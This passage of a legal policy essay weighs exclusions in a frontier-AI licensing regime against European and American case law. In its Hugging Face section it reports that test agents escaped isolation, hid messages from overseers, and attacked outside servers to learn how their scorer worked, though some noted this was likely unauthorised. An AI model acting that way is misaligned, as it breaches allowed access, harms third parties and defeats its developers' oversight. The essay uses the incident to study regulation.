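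The legal scholar Lewis criticised the ruling for departing, by a very narrow majority, from the court's recent decisions on political advertising. The restriction at issue was also limited, since the group could still use newspapers, the internet and broadcast discussion programmes. By contrast, the founder could not train a frontier model at all without a licence.

In *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners, partly because there was no evidence that Parliament had ever seriously weighed whether the ban was still justified. An AI statute would be similarly vulnerable if the legislature copied in a list of disqualifying convictions without debate. The lack of debate would hardly matter under the American rational basis test.

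### Companies that may not bid for public contracts

The Luxembourg court has been less tolerant of rules that allow no contrary proof. Belgium barred anyone who had done research or preparatory work for a public project from bidding for the contract. Such a bidder might know more than its rivals or have shaped the project to suit itself. In *Fabricom SA v Belgian State* (2005), the court, then called the Court of Justice of the European Communities, accepted that this risk was real and that such a bidder need not be treated like every other. But it held that the rule went further than necessary because it gave the bidder no chance to show that its experience could not distort competition in that case.

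The judges also rejected a Belgian rule that let an authority finish examining the bids before deciding whether to exclude a company connected to the one that had done the preparatory work, even if the authority already had all the information it needed. The company might learn of its exclusion too late to do anything about it. A frontier developer whose rivals were already training new models could make the same complaint about a slow licensing authority.

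Greece's constitution barred owners, major shareholders and managers of media companies from holding those positions in companies that contracted with the state. The rule was meant to stop media owners from offering officials favourable coverage in return for a contract, or threatening them with hostile coverage. Michaniki, a building company, used the rule against a competitor that had won a railway contract with a budget of €51.7 million, because the son of one of the competitor's main shareholders sat on the boards of two media companies.

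In *Michaniki AE v Ethniko Simvoulio Radiotileorasis* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Communities objected to Greece's "irrebuttable presumption" that a bidder with media connections would necessarily damage competition, because the bidder could not show that there was no real risk in its own case. The breadth of the class made this problem worse, since a shareholder with only 5 percent could count as a main shareholder. The Court did not question Greece's view that media owners posed a risk, because each country is best placed to judge that.

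The US Supreme Court rejected nearly the same argument in *Weinberger v. Salfi*, where a widow wanted to prove that her marriage was genuine. The contrast between the two courts is only partial, because *Fabricom* and *Michaniki* concerned national rules that interfered with EU legislation meant to open public contracts to competition. The Court of Justice defers more to the EU's own legislature, and usually overturns its complex policy choices only if they are manifestly inappropriate.

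The Court of Justice has applied similar reasoning to licences, however. Italy refused betting licences to companies listed on a stock exchange because it wanted to identify every shareholder and keep out criminals. In *Placanica* (2007), the court held that excluding all listed companies went too far because Italy could have gathered information about their representatives and main shareholders instead.

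The EU's current procurement rules, adopted in 2014, show what its legislature considers a fair exclusion for convictions. A public authority must exclude a company if a court has convicted the company, or someone who directs or controls it, of a listed crime such as corruption, money laundering or fraud against the EU budget. The exclusion generally ends five years after the conviction, unless a court has set a different period. A company can end it sooner by proving that it has compensated the victims, cooperated with investigators and changed its staff or controls. The founder's investor fraud is not a listed crime. An authority could still have treated it as grave professional misconduct, but the exclusion would generally have lasted no more than three years.

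### British barring lists and criminal records

British judges apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. They can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike the Act down. Parliament usually changes the law after such a declaration.

Britain keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Under a 2006 Act, the authority in charge automatically listed people with certain convictions or police cautions. Those with the gravest offences could not object. People with many other offences could object, but only after the authority had listed them, when they might already have lost their jobs. The Royal College of Nursing, a trade union, and four nurses challenged this. In 2010 the High Court held that denying people a chance to respond before listing breached their rights to a fair hearing and to a private life, though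 the judge did not think that everyone needed an oral hearing. In 2012 Parliament gave most of these people a chance to respond first, but kept automatic listing with no chance to respond for the gravest offences.

The Supreme Court considered fixed categories more directly in *R (P) v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019). People applying for sensitive jobs, such as work with children, had to disclose old convictions that fell into categories set by law. Four people objected:

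| Person | Old offence | Rule that required disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Stealing a 99p book and failing to answer bail, while homeless and mentally ill | Disclose everything if there is more than one conviction | Rule disproportionate |
| Lorraine Gallagher | Seat-belt offences on two occasions | The same | Rule disproportionate |
| G | Police reprimands at 13 for sexual activity with younger boys | Disclose youth reprimands for serious offences | Rule disproportionate |
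| W | Assault in a fight between boys when he was 16 | Disclose serious offences whatever their age | Rule upheld |

The majority accepted that Parliament could use categories instead of reviewing each record, because categories make disclosure predictable and officials handle millions of certificates. But each category had to serve its purpose. The rule about multiple convictions was supposed to reveal a habit of offending, yet it applied however minor, different or far apart in time the offences were. Youth reprimands were meant to help children avoid a criminal record, so disclosing them years later defeated their purpose. The government abolished both rules in 2020.

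W lost, although his fight took place in 1982, because the category of serious violence served its purpose even if it fitted him badly. An exclusion for fraud is much more like the rule applied to W than the rules that P and G overturned. But an employer who learns of a conviction can still hire the applicant, and the majority relied partly on that freedom to justify disclosure. A licensing authority that must refuse the founder has no such choice, so a court should require a closer fit between the excluded class and the people in it.

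*Bank Mellat* concerned exclusion by name. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with a large Iranian bank because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed much the same risk, and had not let the bank respond beforehand. That reasoning would have been useful to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, though the justices split five to four on whether the order itself was disproportionate.

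### How far this differs from American law

The methadone patients who lost in *Beazer* would probably have won before the EU Court of Justice if EU law had covered their case. The trial judge had found that an employer could identify the patients who were fit for work, and in *Michaniki* the Court rejected a total ban that ignored a workable alternative. In Europe, an excluded applicant can win by showing that the class is wider than it needs to be, or that she had no way to correct a mistaken assumption about her. She does not first have to prove that she has a right comparable to free speech or gun ownership.

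The founder does, however, need a protected interest, which is much easier to establish under EU law than under the Convention. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation and the freedom to run a business. Under the Convention, she would have to show that losing access to frontier training seriously affected her private life. That would be difficult, because the Strasbourg court generally does not let people complain about the foreseeable consequences of their own crimes. A company that already held a licence would have a stronger claim, since the Convention can protect an existing licence as property.

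European law does not always entitle a member of an excluded class to an individual hearing either. Ždanoka did not get one in 2006, and neither did W. A government can defend an automatic exclusion if it defines the class narrowly, limits the exclusion in time or reviews it regularly, and can show that it considered the alternatives. The founder's best argument would be that a lifetime exclusion for any fraud meets none of those conditions, but she would have very little basis for challenging a five-year exclusion for serious fraud.

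### The EU AI Act and the freedoms a licence would affect

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, and nobody vets the developer's owners or criminal record. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not add a licensing requirement. Since August 2025, developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

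The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Unlike the Greek media rule, the Act lets the developer rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no such risk.

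A developer must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to release a model. The Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the developer's conduct and the model's capabilities. The founder could therefore release a frontier model in Europe on the same terms as anyone else.

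If a single member state introduced a training licence, the licence might conflict with the Act. According to the Act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. The preamble refers to systems, not models, so it is arguable whether this rule covers a licence for training models. National security also remains each country's responsibility.

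A national licence would also affect the EU's economic freedoms. The most relevant is freedom of establishment. The treaty, as quoted in Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *Freedom of establishment*, includes in this freedom the right to "set up and manage undertakings" in another member state on the same terms as that state's own nationals. A licence could also restrict the freedom to provide services if the developer served users across a border, and the free movement of capital if the licence limited who could buy shares. A rule that makes these freedoms harder to use must be suitable and no stricter than necessary, even if it treats everyone alike. The freedoms might not protect an Irish founder with an Irish company and only Irish customers. But if the EU created the licence, she could rely on the Charter without any cross-border element.

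EU law would protect some foreign investors more than others. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), Hungary blocked a Hungarian company from buying a quarry because a Bermudan company indirectly owned the buyer. The EU Court of Justice held that freedom of establishment still protected the buyer, as a company formed in the EU, and that securing local supplies of gravel and sand was not a serious enough reason to block the purchase. Protecting model weights from a hostile government is a far stronger reason. A Norwegian fund with 30 percent of the founder's company could invoke nearly the same freedoms, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area. A Chinese state fund with the same stake probably could not, because a stake that large would usually count as establishment rather than a movement of capital, and freedom of establishment does not extend to investors from outside that area.

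## Testing possible exclusions for frontier AI developers

If Congress licensed frontier training, it could exclude developers on many grounds, and five are plausible enough to test in detail. It could refuse licenses to companies controlled by named foreign states, companies whose owners or officers have certain convictions, companies penalized for earlier AI safety or security breaches, companies below a minimum level of security or resources, or every company outside a fixed list of incumbents. American courts would probably uphold most of these exclusions if they treated a training run as business conduct. It is much less clear that they would make AI safer. For example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and ordinary exclusions would not have stopped OpenAI from training those agents.

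### Whose record counts

The statute has to specify whose convictions or nationality count against an applicant. If it covers only the applicant's own record, and not affiliates or successors, the owners of an excluded company can apply through a new subsidiary that has no record.

An exclusion based on ownership needs a threshold. The TikTok law used 20 percent, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would make private developers name anyone with 5 percent. Congress would also need a rule for adding stakes together, or five funds belonging to one government could each buy 4 percent without reaching either threshold. Control can also come from sources other than shares. A cloud provider that can cut off 100,000 chips in the middle of a training run may have more power over a developer than most of its shareholders do. The officers who matter are those who decide what the company reports and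 how it guards the weights.

Employees with access to the weights need separate treatment. *Certified Safe* would have the application cover the security of every credential that gives access to the model. But it would be unreasonable to refuse a company with thousands of staff because one engineer has a conviction. The pathogen rules offer a better arrangement, in which the laboratory registers and each worker needs her own clearance. Under a similar rule for AI developers, an excluded engineer would lose her access but the company would keep its licence. To exclude engineers by citizenship, Congress would have to require companies to do so, because federal law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over certain non-citizens, such as refugees, unless a law or government contract requires it.

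### Foreign control

A licensing law might exclude companies under Chinese or Russian control because those governments could order them to hand over model weights. Courts would review a federal exclusion leniently. Even if training counted as speech, Congress could cite *TikTok v. Garland*, where the Supreme Court accepted a reasonable inference about what China might do. Courts would review the same law much more strictly if a state passed it.

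An excluded company's best argument would be that its foreign owner cannot access the model's weights. For example, a Chinese state fund might own 30 percent of the company but appoint no directors and have no right to technical information. The government would reply that a large investor can still put pressure on managers, and that nobody can recover weights once a thief has copied them.

That reply is less convincing when the company is well separated from its foreign owner. The Pentagon already lets some foreign-owned companies do classified work if American directors with security clearances take control, and an AI statute could offer a waiver on similar terms. The company should also see the unclassified evidence of foreign control and have a chance to answer it, as the court required in *Ralls*.

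The exclusion would do nothing about a Chinese company that trains in China, since it needs no American licence.

### Convictions

The second exclusion would cover the founder with the ten-year-old fraud conviction. *Certified Safe* notes that a developer might falsify its test results or secretly use a model the regulator has not approved, which is a good reason for this exclusion. Fraud is relevant to that risk, unlike drug possession, so Congress should not borrow another statute's list as it did in the law behind *Hemani*.

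The founder would almost certainly lose under the rational basis test. If training counted as speech, she could argue that the authority should first try closer inspection, since it could read her company's computer logs and rerun its tests without relying on her word. The government would answer that a company running its own data centre can hide a lot from inspectors. But the government would have trouble proving that she is more likely than other executives to hide things, because the research on reoffending covers rearrests, not false safety reports.

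A time limit of seven to ten years would strengthen the exclusion most, along with a waiver that the authority must grant if the applicant proves certain facts, such as full restitution and several years of clean audits.

### Earlier penalties

An earlier penalty for an AI safety breach is more relevant than a fraud conviction, because it concerns the activity that the licence covers. Excluding developers on this ground would easily pass rational basis review. *Hawker* suggests that Congress could even count breaches from before the statute, since it would be setting a qualification rather than adding a punishment.

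Proving the breach is harder, because companies often settle a case by paying a penalty without admitting anything, so no court establishes that the breach happened. Such a company could fairly demand a hearing on whether it did. If the statute counted only final findings that the company had already had a chance to contest, exclusion could follow automatically, as the loss of a licence did for the truck driver in *Dixon v. Love*.

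The exclusion could also discourage reporting, because a developer that might lose its licence over a reported incident has a strong reason not to report it. Congress could reduce that risk by excluding only companies that concealed a breach or ignored an order to fix one. It could also let excluded companies regain eligibility early if they compensated the victims and changed their controls, as EU procurement law does.

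### Minimum security and resources

A security minimum is a condition on the activity, even if the statute describes it as a class of unqualified companies, because a developer can leave the class by improving its security. The right level is hard to choose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. He reported that no AI company met even the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. If Congress had required level three at that time, it would have banned frontier training. A company that narrowly fails should get a list of its deficiencies and a second inspection.

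A minimum level of wealth is harder to justify. Its defenders could say that rich companies can afford safety staff and compensate victims, and courts have long accepted capital requirements for banks and insurers. A challenger would say that the rule just protects large companies from competition. Appeals courts disagree about whether a state may give businesses that protection for its own sake. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit upheld an Oklahoma rule that stopped people from selling coffins without a funeral director's licence, but in 2013 the Fifth Circuit struck down a similar Louisiana rule.

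A wealth minimum would also add little, since a company that cannot raise half a billion dollars cannot train a frontier model anyway. It would mainly hurt applicants such as a group of universities using a government data centre. They should be able to qualify with insurance or a financial guarantee.

### A closed list of incumbents

Congress could license the five leading developers by name and refuse everyone else. Supporters would argue that a short list means fewer companies racing each other and fewer sets of model weights to guard.

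Equal protection might allow this. In 1972 New Orleans banned pushcart food sellers from its French Quarter but exempted anyone who had worked there for at least eight years. Two sellers qualified. Nancy Dukes, who had been there for only about two years, sued. In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the exemption because the city could deal with the problem gradually and protect people who had relied on the old rules. The Court also overruled *Morey v. Doud* (1957), which had struck down an Illinois law exempting American Express by name from rules on selling money orders.

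The list would be highly vulnerable to legal challenge if training counted as speech, because it would resemble a law allowing only existing newspapers to print. It also fails the test of a real class, since no general fact separates a new company from the five on the list. The government's best reply would be that the freeze is temporary. To make that credible, the statute would need an expiry date and published conditions under which a newcomer could join, but those conditions would make the list itself unnecessary.

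| Excluded companies | Reason | Likely scrutiny of a federal law | Strongest challenge | Best reply | Most helpful waiver or hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled from named foreign states | A government could demand the weights | Rational basis; intermediate if training is speech | The owner cannot reach the weights | Investors can apply pressure, and theft is irreversible | Notice of the evidence; waiver for strict separation |
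| Owners or officers with listed convictions | The authority relies on honest reports | Rational basis; at least intermediate if speech | Inspection or individual review would be enough | Inspectors can miss deception | Time limit; waiver on proof of listed facts |
| Earlier AI safety or security penalties | The company has failed at this activity before | Rational basis; at least intermediate if speech | Nobody proved the breach | Only contested, final findings count | Hearing before the penalty; early return after reform |
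| Below a minimum of security or resources | Thieves could take the weights; victims might go unpaid | Rational basis; at least intermediate if speech | Wealth is a poor sign of safety | Banks and insurers face similar rules | Second inspection; insurance in place of capital |
| Outside a fixed list | Fewer developers are easier to supervise | Rational basis; possibly strict if speech | No general fact separates newcomers from incumbents | The freeze is temporary | Expiry date; open route onto the list |

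### The Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in began inside one of the world's leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that excluded developers are more dangerous than others.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself) to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release and was testing under reduced safeguards. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

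Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. But they could all install software from a shared store, and they discovered they could leave each other messages there by creating directories with long names. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

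Most of the agents already had the right flag because they had worked out how to generate it, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and by July 19 agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

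OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. In early July, the software store crashed and the security team rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. But the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

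OpenAI is an American incumbent with enormous resources. Neither its own account nor the outside investigation traces the break-in to an owner's nationality or an officer's criminal record. An exclusion for earlier penalties would have applied only if OpenAI had already been penalized. A minimum security standard might have helped, but only if it covered attacks by agents from inside as well as attempted theft from outside. A form listing the company's owners, officers and employees would not have included the agents.

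One incident cannot prove that a developer's identity is irrelevant. A company controlled by a hostile government might deliberately do something worse, and an accident at OpenAI is no evidence of how likely that is. OpenAI's slow response was also its own failing, and another developer might have stopped testing in May. But a licensing authority would have found that failing by examining OpenAI's conduct, specifically how it handled incidents.

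Agents from developers other than OpenAI have also misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic has reported similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If the exclusion formula were applied to these developers, most of the known danger would lie outside the excluded classes.

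The investigation also shows why excluding companies for past breaches could be counterproductive. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this concern affected how they drafted the report. Their concern was about bad publicity, and developers would be far more reluctant if they could lose a licence.

### Licensing the training run instead

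An activity licence requires no finding about the founder, because every applicant starts without having shown that its training run is safe.

*Certified Safe* sets out how this could work. A board of officials and independent experts would review the developer's plan. The developer would have to predict how capable the model would be at successive checkpoints during training, and have safeguards adequate for a somewhat more capable model than predicted. If a test result at a checkpoint fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its forecast, and in extreme cases the board could pause the run. After training, the developer would have to run further agreed tests before deploying the model.

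Such a licence might have prevented the July attack. Agents first reached the internet during a training run on May 26, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An authority that learned of this could have ordered a pause. But OpenAI would have had to report it, and its own leaders had not grasped its importance. Inspectors could also easily have approved the original isolation plan, because some of the flaws that the agents exploited were previously unknown.

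The proposed checkpoints would also need to change, because they mainly measure a model's capabilities and the July incident depended on what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI later found that probing of its systems and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A licence could require developers to measure such behaviour during training. It could also require the same guardrails in risky internal tests as in public products, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the incident. Still, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

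A law such as the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may have the same gap.

Class screening has one practical advantage, which is that a form about owners and convictions would rarely need to change. An activity licence needs new questions whenever the technology changes, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval for questions they put to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher count up to 208 days for the steps before the final White House review, which can add another 60. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of this process.

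### Objections to any licence

#### Evasion and training abroad

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. They pointed to Falcon, then one of the best open models, which was trained on 384 chips in two months for an estimated cost of less than $1 million. They also noted that training an image recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They thought licensing would provide a few years' delay at most, unless governments adopted drastic surveillance.

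Any fixed level of ability does get cheaper, but the frontier itself has become more expensive. A run that costs $500 million is at least 500 times as expensive as Falcon and much harder to hide. A licence with a rising threshold would cover a handful of conspicuous projects. It would only delay the point at which many people can afford the same abilities, so its value depends on whether governments and developers use that time to prepare.

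Belfield proposes enforcing a licence through the chips needed to train frontier models. Only compliant developers could gather enough of them, and auditors could send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. To deal with training abroad, governments would export advanced chips only to countries with certified licensing systems.

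The plan is more realistic than it sounds, because many stages of the AI supply chain each depend on one to three companies, while each item of nuclear equipment that governments already control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train with far fewer chips or across scattered sites. Governments would also need to cooperate, which could take years or decades to arrange.

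#### Entrenched incumbents

Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that a licence would concentrate the industry. This is hard to reconcile with their first objection, since a licence that nobody can enforce cannot keep competitors out. But the objections could both be partly true if the licence deterred only honest newcomers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) raised the same concern about smaller developers.

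*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI says the framework would protect start-ups. Khan replies that the required audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" just as a start-up reached the frontier, and that the outcome depends entirely on where the threshold is set and who pays.

An audit costs little compared with a frontier training run, and *Certified Safe* suggests subsidies for smaller companies. Uncertainty is a more serious barrier, because investors may refuse to put up half a billion dollars if they cannot tell whether the company will get its licence. Clear conditions, a firm deadline and early advice on whether an owner or officer falls into an excluded class would help.

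#### Regulatory capture

Large developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and they may use that advantage to shape the rules. Under OpenAI's framework, the government's AI testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it tests. Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. She thinks government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers.

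The aviation authority, which *Certified Safe* takes as its model, is a mixed example. The proposal cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, which excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The authority had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

The remedies for regulatory capture and for slow rulemaking conflict. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from public consultation on its rules because consultation takes too long. Khan regards consultation as one of the main defences against capture. Agencies can already skip it for good cause, as aviation officials did in 2003 with rules that let them revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds. A sensible compromise would let an AI authority change its tests immediately in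 an emergency, but the change would expire unless the authority consulted the public within a few months.

A list of excluded classes leaves officials less to negotiate about, so companies have less to gain by lobbying them. The lobbying would move to Congress, where an established developer could propose seemingly neutral exclusions that cover its rivals.

#### Weak technical standards

American aviation rules are very specific. For example, a two-engine aeroplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at 400 feet after take-off. Nobody can yet write a comparably precise rule for losing control of an AI model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug licensing would work, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed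 a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents must be reported.

The hardest objection to answer is that the authority may be unable to specify what counts as safe. An activity licence would then become a may-issue law, under which officials approve the companies they trust. The burden of proof would also matter greatly, because a developer required to prove its model safe might never be able to do so.

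Some requirements are much easier to define than safety as a whole. An inspector can check whether agents can reach the internet, whether staff must report an escape, and whether someone has the authority to stop a test. OpenAI would have failed a drill on the reporting requirement in May. A legislature could start with requirements like these and add tests of the model as researchers develop them. Excluding people with convictions is no substitute, because a conviction is easy to check but may have nothing to do with whether the agents will escape.

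### Lawful exclusions and legitimate ones

An exclusion is lawful if a legislature had the power to enact it and a court would uphold it. It is legitimate if the government also justifies it publicly, applies it even-handedly and can correct it when it goes wrong. In American law, exclusions are often lawful without being legitimate, because a court using the rational basis test will accept a reason that nobody in Congress ever gave.

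The closed list is the clearest example. A court might uphold it under *Dukes*, but a company outside the list would have no public explanation of what it lacked and no way to acquire it. If the incumbents had helped to draft the statute, the public would have good reason to suspect that safety was an excuse. Discussing OpenAI's framework, Khan similarly argues that officials who merely ratify a company's proposal have not made a democratic choice.

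Exclusions that look more respectable can still treat similar conduct differently. The founder pleaded guilty to fraud, while an executive who told investors the same lies might have paid a civil settlement and avoided a conviction. A law that excluded only the founder would be lawful, but it would partly favour people with better lawyers. The exclusion for earlier penalties has the same weakness. Most major developers have had incidents, and the exclusion would cover only those that a prosecutor chose to pursue. Congress could reduce this unfairness by covering serious civil findings of deception as well as convictions, and by requiring regulators to publish their reasons for not penalising a reported breach.

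Many governments, including that of the United States, can legally compel companies to hand over information, so this power does not explain why a foreign-control exclusion would bar Chinese companies and admit Norwegian ones. The real reason is that the United States regards China as an adversary. That is a respectable reason, but Congress should state it and set criteria for adding and removing countries, so that a president cannot list a country over an unrelated trade dispute.

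A legitimate process can also be unlawful. An agency that publishes clear standards, hears every developer and explains each refusal still cannot require a licence unless Congress has given it that power. Conversely, the export controls that stopped two of Anthropic's models in June may have been lawful, but the government had published no standard for judging them.

Correcting mistakes may be the hardest of the three requirements to meet. An accident may eventually reveal that the authority wrongly licensed a developer, but a developer that is wrongly refused never trains the model that would have shown the mistake, so officials see only that no disaster followed. Conditional waivers would help, because an excluded developer could train under close supervision and officials could compare its conduct with that of other developers.
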